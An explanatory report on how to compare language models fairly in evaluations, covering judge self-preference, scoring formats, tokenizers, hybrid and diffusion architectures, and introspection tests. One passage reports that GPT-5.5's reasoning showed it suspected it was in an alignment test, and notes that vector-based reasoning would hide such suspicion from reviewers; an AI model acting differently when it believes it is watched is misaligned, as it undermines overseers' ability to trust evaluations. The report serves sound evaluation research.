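When no rule can grade an answer, most evaluators use a second language model as the grader. The grader may favour models from its own developer, and how much this happens seems to depend on what the evaluator asks it to do.

A grader has little room for favouritism when it checks answers against a known correct one. Hua and colleagues had both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini grade answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and gave them the correct answers. No model's accuracy differed by more than 0.8 points between the two graders. The largest difference was for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored slightly lower when it graded itself.

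In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge which of two answers by other models from those families was better. Their analysis shows that a judge's bias towards its own family is easy to measure wrongly. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, counting a win as 1 and a tie as a half, and gave the other families' answers 46% on average. The other three judges also gave Qwen's answers 54.4%, so much of the 16-point difference arose because Qwen wrote better answers. The Qwen judge's extra support for its own family was 7.6 points.

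With Yi, the same mistake hides a bias. The Yi judge supported Yi's answers about as much as other models' answers, so it looked impartial. But it gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%, again a difference of 7.6 points. The correct method is to hold the candidate fixed and compare judges, which isolates the interaction between judge and candidate. On this measure, all four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This may be partly because the judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

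These judges are fairly old, but newer evidence on medical answers supports the same conclusion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge in a panel ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. That is about as large as the whole spread between five models in the middle of the ranking, whose average ranks ran from 3.37 to 4.62. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that frontier judges were more lenient towards their own model families. Its judges decided whether a response was acceptable, which may be harder to bias than a ranking. The two studies also covered different subjects and used different judges, so their results don't settle the matter.

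Graders also have faults unrelated to developers. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order in which a grader saw two answers, it picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. To correct for this, they ran both orders and recorded a tie when the results conflicted, but this also discards any real preference in those pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the grader's instructions changed the preferred answer on two or three of ten questions, depending on the grader, but ten questions are very few and both graders were small, older models.

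An evaluator who can supply a correct answer should give it to the judge and ask only whether the response matches it. If the task requires a preference, a panel with the same number of judges from each developer is safer than a single judge. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on the panel changed 18.5% of the pairwise results compared with a balanced panel.

### Likelihood scoring and written answers

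In the tasks so far, the model writes an answer. Multiple-choice questions can also be scored by reading off the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

In written-answer scoring, the model writes an answer such as "B" and the harness compares it with the key. In likelihood scoring, the harness computes the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. If the prompt lists the options, the harness can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the list, and the harness puts each answer, such as "basalt" or "iron", after the question and compares the probabilities of the words.

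In the cloze format, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to be less probable even when they are correct. A common correction is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, but that number depends on the tokenizer. Dividing by the number of characters avoids this dependence, but Gu and colleagues noticed that it slightly helps some models on yes-or-no questions because "yes" is one character longer than "no". For answers with unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub", they compare the answer's probability after the question with its probability after only the word "Answer:".

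Likelihood scoring needs the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but closed APIs don't always provide them, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* points out. Some architectures, such as diffusion models, give no exact likelihood. Likelihood scoring also fits poorly with models that reason before answering, because the probability of "B" straight after the question reflects what the model would say without reasoning. Written answers are therefore the practical choice for comparing frontier models.

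The two methods can rank models differently, and in 2023 this caused a public puzzle. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a leaderboard that included MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face compared three implementations of the test and found these scores, among others, in per cent:

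| Model | Most probable letter (original code) | Written letter (Stanford's HELM) | Most probable full answer (EleutherAI's harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by 7 or 8 points in the first two columns and lost by 4 in the third. The first two methods nearly agreed, possibly because all three implementations gave the models five solved examples. They could have differed a lot, since a model whose most probable next word isn't a letter can still get a question right in the original code but not in HELM. The third method gave very different results because it scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their code to match the original.

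Gu and colleagues explain why no single format works for base models of every strength. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with lettered options but only 69.0% in the cloze format. Weak models do worse with lettered options because they haven't yet learned to answer with a letter. One 7-billion-parameter model scored at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze scores were already informative. The OLMES standard therefore runs both formats and keeps each model's better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, still follows this rule. It's a sensible compromise, although picking the higher of two noisy scores makes all the results slightly too high.

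### How much the format still matters

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that changes only superficial features of a prompt, such as capital letters, colons, spacing and the numbering of options. With ten random formats tried on each of 53 tasks, the median gap in score between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest reported gap was 76 points, for LLaMA 2 13B.

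Using the same prompt format for every model didn't guarantee a fair ranking, because a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA 2 13B or LLaMA 2 70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues concluded that evaluators should report a range of scores over several formats.

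Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly used likelihoods, and their spreads were even larger when they matched text rigidly. In Hua and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when the model wrote its answers and another model checked them. With the same change in scoring, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models in the study.

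That is strong evidence about averages on an easy benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended a good deal on the template. Human markers also found that Gemma 2 was either right on all twelve templates or wrong on all twelve for just 52% of a sample of GPQA Diamond questions. The wording still changed many answers, but most of the changes cancelled out in the total.

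More recent models seem to be less sensitive to the prompt, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, but it rules out swings like those of 2023. Epoch AI thinks the prompt usually affects modern reasoning models only slightly in tests like this one, but much more in tests of agents.

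Changing the type of question, however, can change both scores and rankings. Gringras gave five models the same items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. Without the options, the models' average safety score rose by 4.8 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 9.2 points. (The paper's BBQ figure replaces the 16.2 points given in an earlier blog post about the study.) The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 with the options and Claude Opus 4.6 without them.

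Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers by extraction and the open-ended ones with a language model, so some of these differences may come from the scoring. The opposite result on MMLU makes it unlikely that the grader was lenient about everything. Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest, since Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and came first in one of the two formats, and asks for an independent replication with software built by a different model.

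A harness can change the question format by accident. One harness Gringras tested has the model split each question into parts, answer them separately and then combine the answers. The splitting usually removed the answer options, so the model worked on open-ended questions and saw the options again only at the end. Safety scores in this harness were 7.3 points lower on average. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might have concluded that splitting up a task makes models less safe.

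### Comparing loss across tokenizers

Evaluators can also use likelihoods to compare models without asking any questions. They record the probability the model gives each token in a passage of ordinary text before the model sees it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's loss, measured in nats. A model that predicts the passage well has a low average loss per token.

This average is not comparable between models with different tokenizers, because they divide the passage into different numbers of pieces. Suppose a sentence of 60 bytes is 12 tokens for Model A and 15 tokens for Model B:

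| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 15 |
| Loss per token | 2.5 nats | 2.1 nats |
| Loss for the whole sentence | 30 nats | 31.5 nats |
| The same in bits | 43.3 | 45.4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Model A predicts the sentence better, even though Model B has a lower average loss per token. Model A's total loss is 1.5 nats lower, so it gives the sentence about 4.5 times as high a probability (e^1.5). Model B has the lower average because its tokens are shorter, and the second half of a word is often easy to guess from the first half.

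The solution is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text:

bits per byte = (tokens × loss per token in nats) ÷ (bytes × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. For Model A, this gives 30 ÷ (60 × 0.693) = 0.72.

Both models must predict the same text. Comparing one model's score on English with another's on Hindi would be meaningless, partly because a Hindi letter takes three bytes in the usual encoding and an English letter takes one. The measure also has the same access problem as likelihood scoring. It only shows how well a model predicts text, and training a model to follow instructions can make it much more useful but worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

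### What a common format leaves out

The restrictions that let every model take a test also limit what the test can measure. If the evaluator turns every graph into a list of numbers, the test can't compare how well the models read graphs. Multiple-choice questions are similarly limited, because a model can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others, without producing its own answer.

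A shared format can also hide differences the test was meant to find. Gu and colleagues tested fifteen models on ARC-Challenge, and the eight weakest scored close to chance with lettered options. An evaluator using only that format would have thought those eight about equally bad, although the cloze format showed clear differences between them. But the cloze format made differences among the strong models harder to see.

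With frontier models, the differences that a plain format hides are more likely to be in memory, tool use and long tasks. Short text questions avoid the memory problem that GPT-5.6 Sol had in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, because the model doesn't have to remember anything from one question to the next. But two models with the same score on these questions may still perform very differently on a week-long project.

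## Comparing transformers with other architectures

Someone comparing a transformer with a model of another design may want to know whether the design causes the difference in scores, or only which finished model is better. To show that the design is the cause, researchers have to train both models at the same size, on the same data and with the same amount of computation. Outsiders can't do this with frontier models, so they can usually find out only which finished model does better on a given test.

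The test can also give misleading results, even when the training is perfectly matched, because tasks and scoring rules that work for transformers can fail on other architectures.

### State-space and hybrid models

A transformer's attention layers keep a record of every token in the text so far, so the memory they need grows with the length of the text. State-space models such as Mamba, and the closely related linear recurrent networks, compress the text into a state of fixed size. Hybrid models combine both kinds of layer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that a standard attention layer needs 512 MiB of memory for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer in their hybrid needs about 1 MiB for a text of any length.

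A fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text, which matters most when a task requires exact copying. For *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then asked the models to look up numbers in invented phone books. The transformer was almost always right with phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, its training length. Both Mamba models started to fail at around 500 tokens. Their wrong answers tended to share several digits with the correct number, but exact-match scoring gives no credit for that.

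The choice of benchmarks affected which model scored higher. On five common tests that require little copying, Mamba-2 averaged 68.6% and the transformer 67.9%. When Waleffe and colleagues also included MMLU, with and without solved examples, the transformer averaged 60.6% and Mamba-2 57.3%.

MMLU is supposed to test knowledge, so they checked whether the question format was responsible. With five solved examples, the models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens had these scores in per cent:

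| MMLU format | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options listed, most probable letter | 46.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| Options listed, most probable full answer | 46.6 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Cloze (no options listed) | 39.2 | 39.3 | 38.2 |

The gap between the transformer and Mamba-2 was 17 points when the models answered by letter and only 1 point in the cloze format. If the cloze scores replaced the letter scores in the overall average, Mamba-2 would lead 59.8% to 59.4%. Waleffe and colleagues conclude that the models had the same knowledge, but that the Mamba models needed more training to connect an answer's content to its letter. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the cloze format the correct one. Under the OLMES rule of keeping each model's better format, the transformer would still lead Mamba-2 by 8 points.

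After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, the MMLU gap with letter answers had shrunk to 1.4 points, so that gap was largely due to training. The longer run also used larger batches and higher learning rates, so the extra text may not be the only reason the gap shrank. The phone-book failures remained, which makes the copying gap look like a consequence of the architecture.

A model may copy badly because it hasn't learned to use its memory well. Waleffe and colleagues expected that training on phone books would help. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) describes a test that measures how well a fixed-state model copies passages before and after training on copying. As the model copies, it receives the correct preceding tokens, so it can guess some of the next ones from those alone. The experiment therefore includes a control in which the model wasn't shown the passage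 beforehand, and only the accuracy above that control is due to memory.

### Hybrids and the length of the test

A few attention layers seem to be enough to remove the copying problem. Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 4 attention layers out of 56. It beat the transformer on all 12 of their standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and a version adapted to long texts made no mistakes with phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that attention layers in hybrids retrieve information, while the other layers help determine what to retrieve. Results for pure state-space models are therefore a poor guide to hybrids, which include released models such as Nemotron-H and Qwen 3.5.

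Merrill and colleagues built a hybrid by replacing three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with recurrent layers. They then compared the hybrid with Olmo 3. On RULER, a benchmark that tests finding and combining information in long texts, which model did better depended on the length of the text.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
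|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

At 4,000 tokens, the transformer, Olmo 3, scores 3 points higher than the hybrid. At 64,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues report that the hybrid leads by 14 points, but that figure compares the hybrid adapted with DroPE to Olmo 3 adapted with YaRN. When both use YaRN, the hybrid leads by 6 points. Switching the hybrid to DroPE adds the other 8, and the comparison doesn't include Olmo 3 with DroPE.

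An average can hide this kind of trade-off. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) measured the loss of a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on matched data. Averaged over all tokens, the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same loss. The recurrent model did better on content words that didn't repeat earlier text, but its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the other two models on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence.

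Which model has the lower average loss can then depend on the share of copied tokens in the test text. Suppose a recurrent model's loss is 0.15 nats higher than a transformer's on each copied token and 0.03 nats lower on every other token. If s is the share of copied tokens, the models tie when 0.15s = 0.03(1 − s), which gives s = 1/6, or about 17%. The transformer does better only when the share is higher than that. Li and Merrill recommend reporting the loss on copied and uncopied tokens separately, which takes little extra work because both come from the same run.

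### Diffusion models and approximate likelihoods

Masked diffusion models don't have to write from left to right. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that starts with an answer consisting entirely of blanks. It predicts all the blanks at once, usually keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest and repeats.

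This causes trouble for likelihood scoring, in which the harness picks the option that the model considers most probable. An ordinary, or autoregressive, model gives the probability of each token after the ones before it. The chain rule of probability says that the product of these is the exact probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

A diffusion model can fill in the same text in many different orders, and the product of the token probabilities may differ between orders. The exact probability is an average over all the orders, but a 20-token answer has about 2.4 billion billion of them. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that evaluators therefore compute a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

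An invented example with a two-token answer, "yellow fever", shows the difference. The model fills in one token at a time, in random order.

| Order | First token | Second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow", then "fever" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "fever", then "yellow" | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The exact probability is the average of the two products, (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. The ELBO averages their logarithms, which corresponds to a probability of √(0.40 × 0.10) = 0.20. An autoregressive model that gave the answer a probability of 0.22 would appear to beat the diffusion model, although the diffusion model's exact probability is higher.

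For longer answers, evaluators have to estimate the bound by sampling. LLaDA's procedure blanks out a random number l of the answer's L tokens, adds up the log-probabilities of the missing tokens, and multiplies the sum by L/l. It averages over many draws because a single draw in the example can correspond to a probability from 0.125 to 0.64. Nie, Zhu and colleagues found 128 draws sufficient for stable results, so a question with four options takes 512 passes through the network.

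Researchers disagree about how much the bound's error matters. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) treats it as negligible for a well-trained model. In the example, perfect training would make both orders give the same product, and the bound would then be exact. *TUBE* (2026) argues that a lower bound alone can't support a rigorous comparison with autoregressive models, and adds an upper bound. If the autoregressive model's exact value lies outside the two bounds, the ranking is clear. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) argues that lower bounds are also unreliable for comparing diffusion models with each other, because the gap between the bound and the true value varies with the model's design.

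The error may be small in multiple-choice tests. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared a 128-sample bound with DUEL, an exact scoring method. DUEL gave higher accuracy for every type of diffusion model tested, but the gain for a standard masked diffusion model was only about 0.4 points on average. When the answer is a single letter, one pass gives the exact probability because there is only one blank and one possible order for filling it. LLaDA's developers scored MMLU this way.

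### Scoring rules and settings that favour the diffusion model

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bound with a different rule for LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA. Each option is scored by revealing its tokens one at a time, each time choosing the remaining token to which the model gives the highest probability. For "yellow fever", this means revealing "yellow" first, which gives a score of 0.40.

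The rule's score is higher than the exact probability of 0.25 because the rule uses the answer to pick the order, which a model writing its own answer couldn't do. The developers acknowledge that the score isn't a likelihood estimate. It is a reasonable way to rank several options with one model, but it isn't comparable with another model's likelihood. The new rule raised iLLaDA's accuracy by 1.3 points on PIQA, 0.6 on ARC-Challenge and 2.3 on HellaSwag, all multiple-choice benchmarks.

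LLaDA's developers also tried five values of a setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the answer on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and reported the best result for each benchmark. This inflates LLaDA's scores, and the autoregressive models had no equivalent setting to tune.

Written answers avoid the likelihood problem, but they depend on how the harness fills in the blanks. These are LLaDA's scores in per cent on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, under three rules:

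| Rule for choosing which predictions to keep | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Highest probability first | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Highest probability first, within blocks from left to right | 64.4 | 73.8 |

A harness that applied the base model's best rule to the instruction-trained model would cut its score by 61 points. During training, the developers padded short answers with end-of-text tokens, so without blocks the model fills too much of its answer with them. Accuracy also rose as the number of steps approached the number of tokens in the answer. An evaluator who runs a diffusion model with default settings should check a few responses before believing a low score.

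Likelihood scoring can also miss a model's strengths. Some diffusion models can correct tokens they have already written, but *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) points out that ranking fixed options by the ELBO gives them no chance to do so. It adds that these models tend to have worse likelihoods but write better text. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends reporting both likelihoods and results on written tasks where possible.

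### Models that reason without writing

Looped models run the same layers several times before they produce a token. Latent-reasoning models pass internal vectors between steps where ordinary reasoning models write words. Both can do a lot of computation without producing any text.

For models that write out their reasoning, the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much work they do. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on a puzzle for which Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Such comparisons fail if one of the models is looped, meaning that it runs its layers several times per token. A looped model that runs its layers eight times per token and writes 200 tokens does about as much work as an unlooped model of the same size that writes 1,600. A report that counted only tokens would therefore understate the looped model's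 work by a factor of about eight.

Token counts can be misleading for other architectures too. Each step of a diffusion model processes the whole answer, so a 512-token answer takes about twice as much computation in 512 steps as in 256. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that some hybrids can solve certain problems with less written working than a transformer needs. The result has not been measured in trained models, but it suggests that a shared token limit could affect a transformer more than a hybrid. Computation, time or cost is a better basis for comparing effort across architectures.

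Tests that read a model's reasoning have a more serious problem, because a model may reason in vectors instead of text. Apollo read GPT-5.5's reasoning and found signs that the model suspected it was in an alignment test. If the model had reasoned in vectors, the same search would have found nothing, whatever the model suspected. The correct entry in a results table would then be "not measurable", because 0% would imply that the model suspected nothing. Reasoning that a developer keeps private is different, because it still exists as text that the developer can read.

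An evaluator can still compare such a model's scores with and without a warning like Apollo's about the consequences of scoring high. This comparison works for any architecture, but it can miss a suspicion that doesn't affect the answers. Researchers with access to the network could also look for signs of suspicion in its activations.

Some benchmark results already include small networks that reason in a hidden state as well as language models. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, keeps a draft answer and a hidden state. It updates the hidden state several times, then revises the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, it starts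 from random parameter values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes.

These results show that a tiny network can learn to solve some of the puzzles. But neither network started from a general language model, and neither could attempt a GPQA question. Their scores shouldn't appear in a ranking of general-purpose models without a label that explains this.

### Whether the architecture is the cause

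Even carefully matched comparisons usually contain some differences besides architecture. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion, a difference probably too small to matter much. During the main phase of training, the hybrid reached the same MMLU accuracy as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer tokens. At the end of that phase, it was ahead in mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind in programming, where it scored 17.1% and Olmo 3 scored 19.6%.

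After a further phase called mid-training, the hybrid led in all five areas tested, including programming. For the hybrid's mid-training, however, Merrill and colleagues also doubled the batch size and used a data mixture that had gone through additional light filtering. The results from the main phase are therefore better evidence about the architecture, and they are less favourable to the hybrid.

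Comparing diffusion and autoregressive models by likelihood can be misleading even when the models are otherwise matched. An earlier study found that masked diffusion models needed 16 times as much computation as autoregressive ones to reach the same likelihood. Nie, Zhu and colleagues object that the diffusion figure is only a bound on the likelihood, while the autoregressive figure is exact. They trained one model of each kind, both with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same architecture apart from the method of generation, and compared them on benchmark tasks. At larger sizes, they compared an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with a 7-billion-parameter autoregressive one because they lacked the resources for a closer match.

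The comparison between iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, is between finished products. Before instruction training, iLLaDA averages 63.9% on eight benchmarks and Qwen averages 63.3%. More than half of that lead comes from iLLaDA's new scoring rule. The Qwen scores come from another paper, and the ARC-Challenge score is a doubtful basis for comparison. It is 51.5% here but 63.7% in the LLaDA paper, where the prompt contained 25 solved examples. With the higher score, Qwen would have the higher average.

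After instruction training, Qwen scores 77.1% and iLLaDA 67.1%. This difference is useful to someone choosing between the two models, but it is weak evidence against diffusion, because Qwen was trained on 18 trillion tokens and iLLaDA on 12 trillion, and only Qwen then went through reinforcement learning. Nie, Min and colleagues think the reinforcement learning explains most of the gap, but they haven't tested this, and they say their study has no fully matched autoregressive model.

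Frontier models differ in all these ways at once. If a hybrid from one company beats a transformer from another, the evaluator can report which product won and on which tasks, but can't attribute the win to architecture. Knowing that one of them is a hybrid is still a reason to test exact copying and several text lengths, and to report each separately.

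## Tests built for one model, and what they cost

In the tests described so far, evaluators give every model text and score its output, which isn't enough to answer some questions. When a model writes that it notices an odd thought, for example, it may be reporting something in its own network or imitating the many people who have written about their thoughts. Because the words are the same in both cases, an evaluator has to intervene in the network itself to tell them apart, and much of that work is specific to one model.

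### Altering a model's activations

Researchers call a test white-box if it reads or changes a network's internal activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used a white-box method called concept injection on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey recorded each model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" plus the word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in that model.

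Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added one of the vectors to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then name the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. Adding a vector didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the vectors weren't simply making it agreeable.

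Lindsey used the same method for all nine models, but with separate vectors for each, and compared them at the layer and strength that worked best for each. That is reasonable because networks differ in depth, but the best of many noisy results tends to be too high. With 50 trials, one per word, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 points. It would be safer to choose the layer using 25 of the words and report the result on the other 25.

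Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the Claude models, so several groups have tried it on open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B detected some injections and gave no false alarms with the original prompt. The experimenters could also trace how Gemma detected them. Some features in the layers soon after the injection respond to it and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no".

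White-box access also let the experimenters elicit more of the model's ability. When they removed the direction linked to refusal from Gemma's activations, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Someone who had only asked the model questions would have badly underestimated what it could detect.

The trials without an injection matter because a model may report an injected thought whether or not there is one. The base version of Gemma reported one in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without.

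It is still unclear whether these models are introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could pass Lindsey's test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that anyone has changed its activations. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook these for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. This control improves on the original design, but Singh and colleagues couldn't run it on the Claude models that produced the original result.

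Replications also disagree about whether models can tell what was injected. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models notice an anomaly but can't identify the concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model nine concepts to choose from. With one prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the right answer, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

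### The same prompt can help one model and hurt another

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried giving models a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier internal states. These are the resulting accuracies at detecting an injection, where 50% is chance:

| | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 50.1% | 75.2% |
| With the document | 69.6% | 37.9% |

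On these figures, Llama is far ahead without the document and far behind with it, so the interaction between model and prompt is large enough to reverse the ranking.

Qwen 32B's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 84% across 24 prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found a detection signal in the network's later layers that a test of written answers alone would have missed. The signal was present even when the model's most likely answer was "no", but it faded just before the output.

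### Retraining a model for the test

Some tests of self-knowledge require fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a set of examples. The best-known early one is in *Looking Inward* (2024), where Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their response to a certain prompt. The correct answer was whatever the model wrote when given that prompt in a separate conversation.

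Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour at first, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of it. A good score might then just reflect patterns learned from the examples. To check this, they trained a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicted itself better than the second did, it might be using information that an outside observer doesn't have.

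| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its accuracy at predicting itself | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Training each model to predict the other was important because, if GPT-4o alone had predicted itself better, the reason could have been that it was the stronger model. More training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. But Llama's advantage disappeared on a more practical question, whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%.

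*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does only because the two differ in training data or in how they learn. Swapping their roles doesn't fully answer this objection, because each model's own habits could be easier for it to learn.

Newer results conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same kind of cross-training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different test and reports an advantage: models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than other models' explanations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, which seems right.

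This design has every model predict itself and every other model, so N models need N × N training runs. Four models need 16 runs and twenty need 400. Binder and colleagues used only four models and still skipped some of the runs involving GPT-4 because they lacked the computing power. With one comparison model for each target, twenty models would need only 40 runs, but the results would depend on the choice of comparison model.

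Fine-tuning also changes the behaviour that the evaluator is trying to predict, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) describe in *Strangers to Themselves*. Binder and colleagues accounted for this by using each model's behaviour after training as the answer key. This makes the test internally consistent, but the score applies to the retrained model, not the one the public uses.

### Separate answer keys

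Questions about a model itself can have a different correct answer for each model. For example, "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true only when GPT-4o writes it. Many questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) depend on the model's identity and circumstances. The dataset has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In some of its tasks, the model must state facts about itself, recognise its own text or work out whether it is in deployment (*The Self-Execution Benchmark*, 2025).

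Some of these tasks can use the same answer key for every model. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused some of the tasks to test 18 models. One question is whether the model could better persuade someone by writing thoughtful messages or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty, and the answer is the same for every chatbot. However, a test of whether a model recognises its own writing needs a new sample from each model. A question about a model's training needs facts that may be known only to its developer, and many developers don't publish them.

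Other tests ask every model the same questions, but the answer key depends on each model's own performance. Li and colleagues give a model difficult questions and then ask whether it thinks it knows how to solve each one. The model gets credit for saying yes when its answer was right and no when its answer was wrong.

This scoring rule can make a more accurate model appear better at telling which questions it can answer, even when it has shown no such ability. If two models always output "yes", and one answers 90% of the questions correctly and the other 50%, they score 90% and 50%. A fairer measure is whether a model outputs "yes" more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Neither of these models does.

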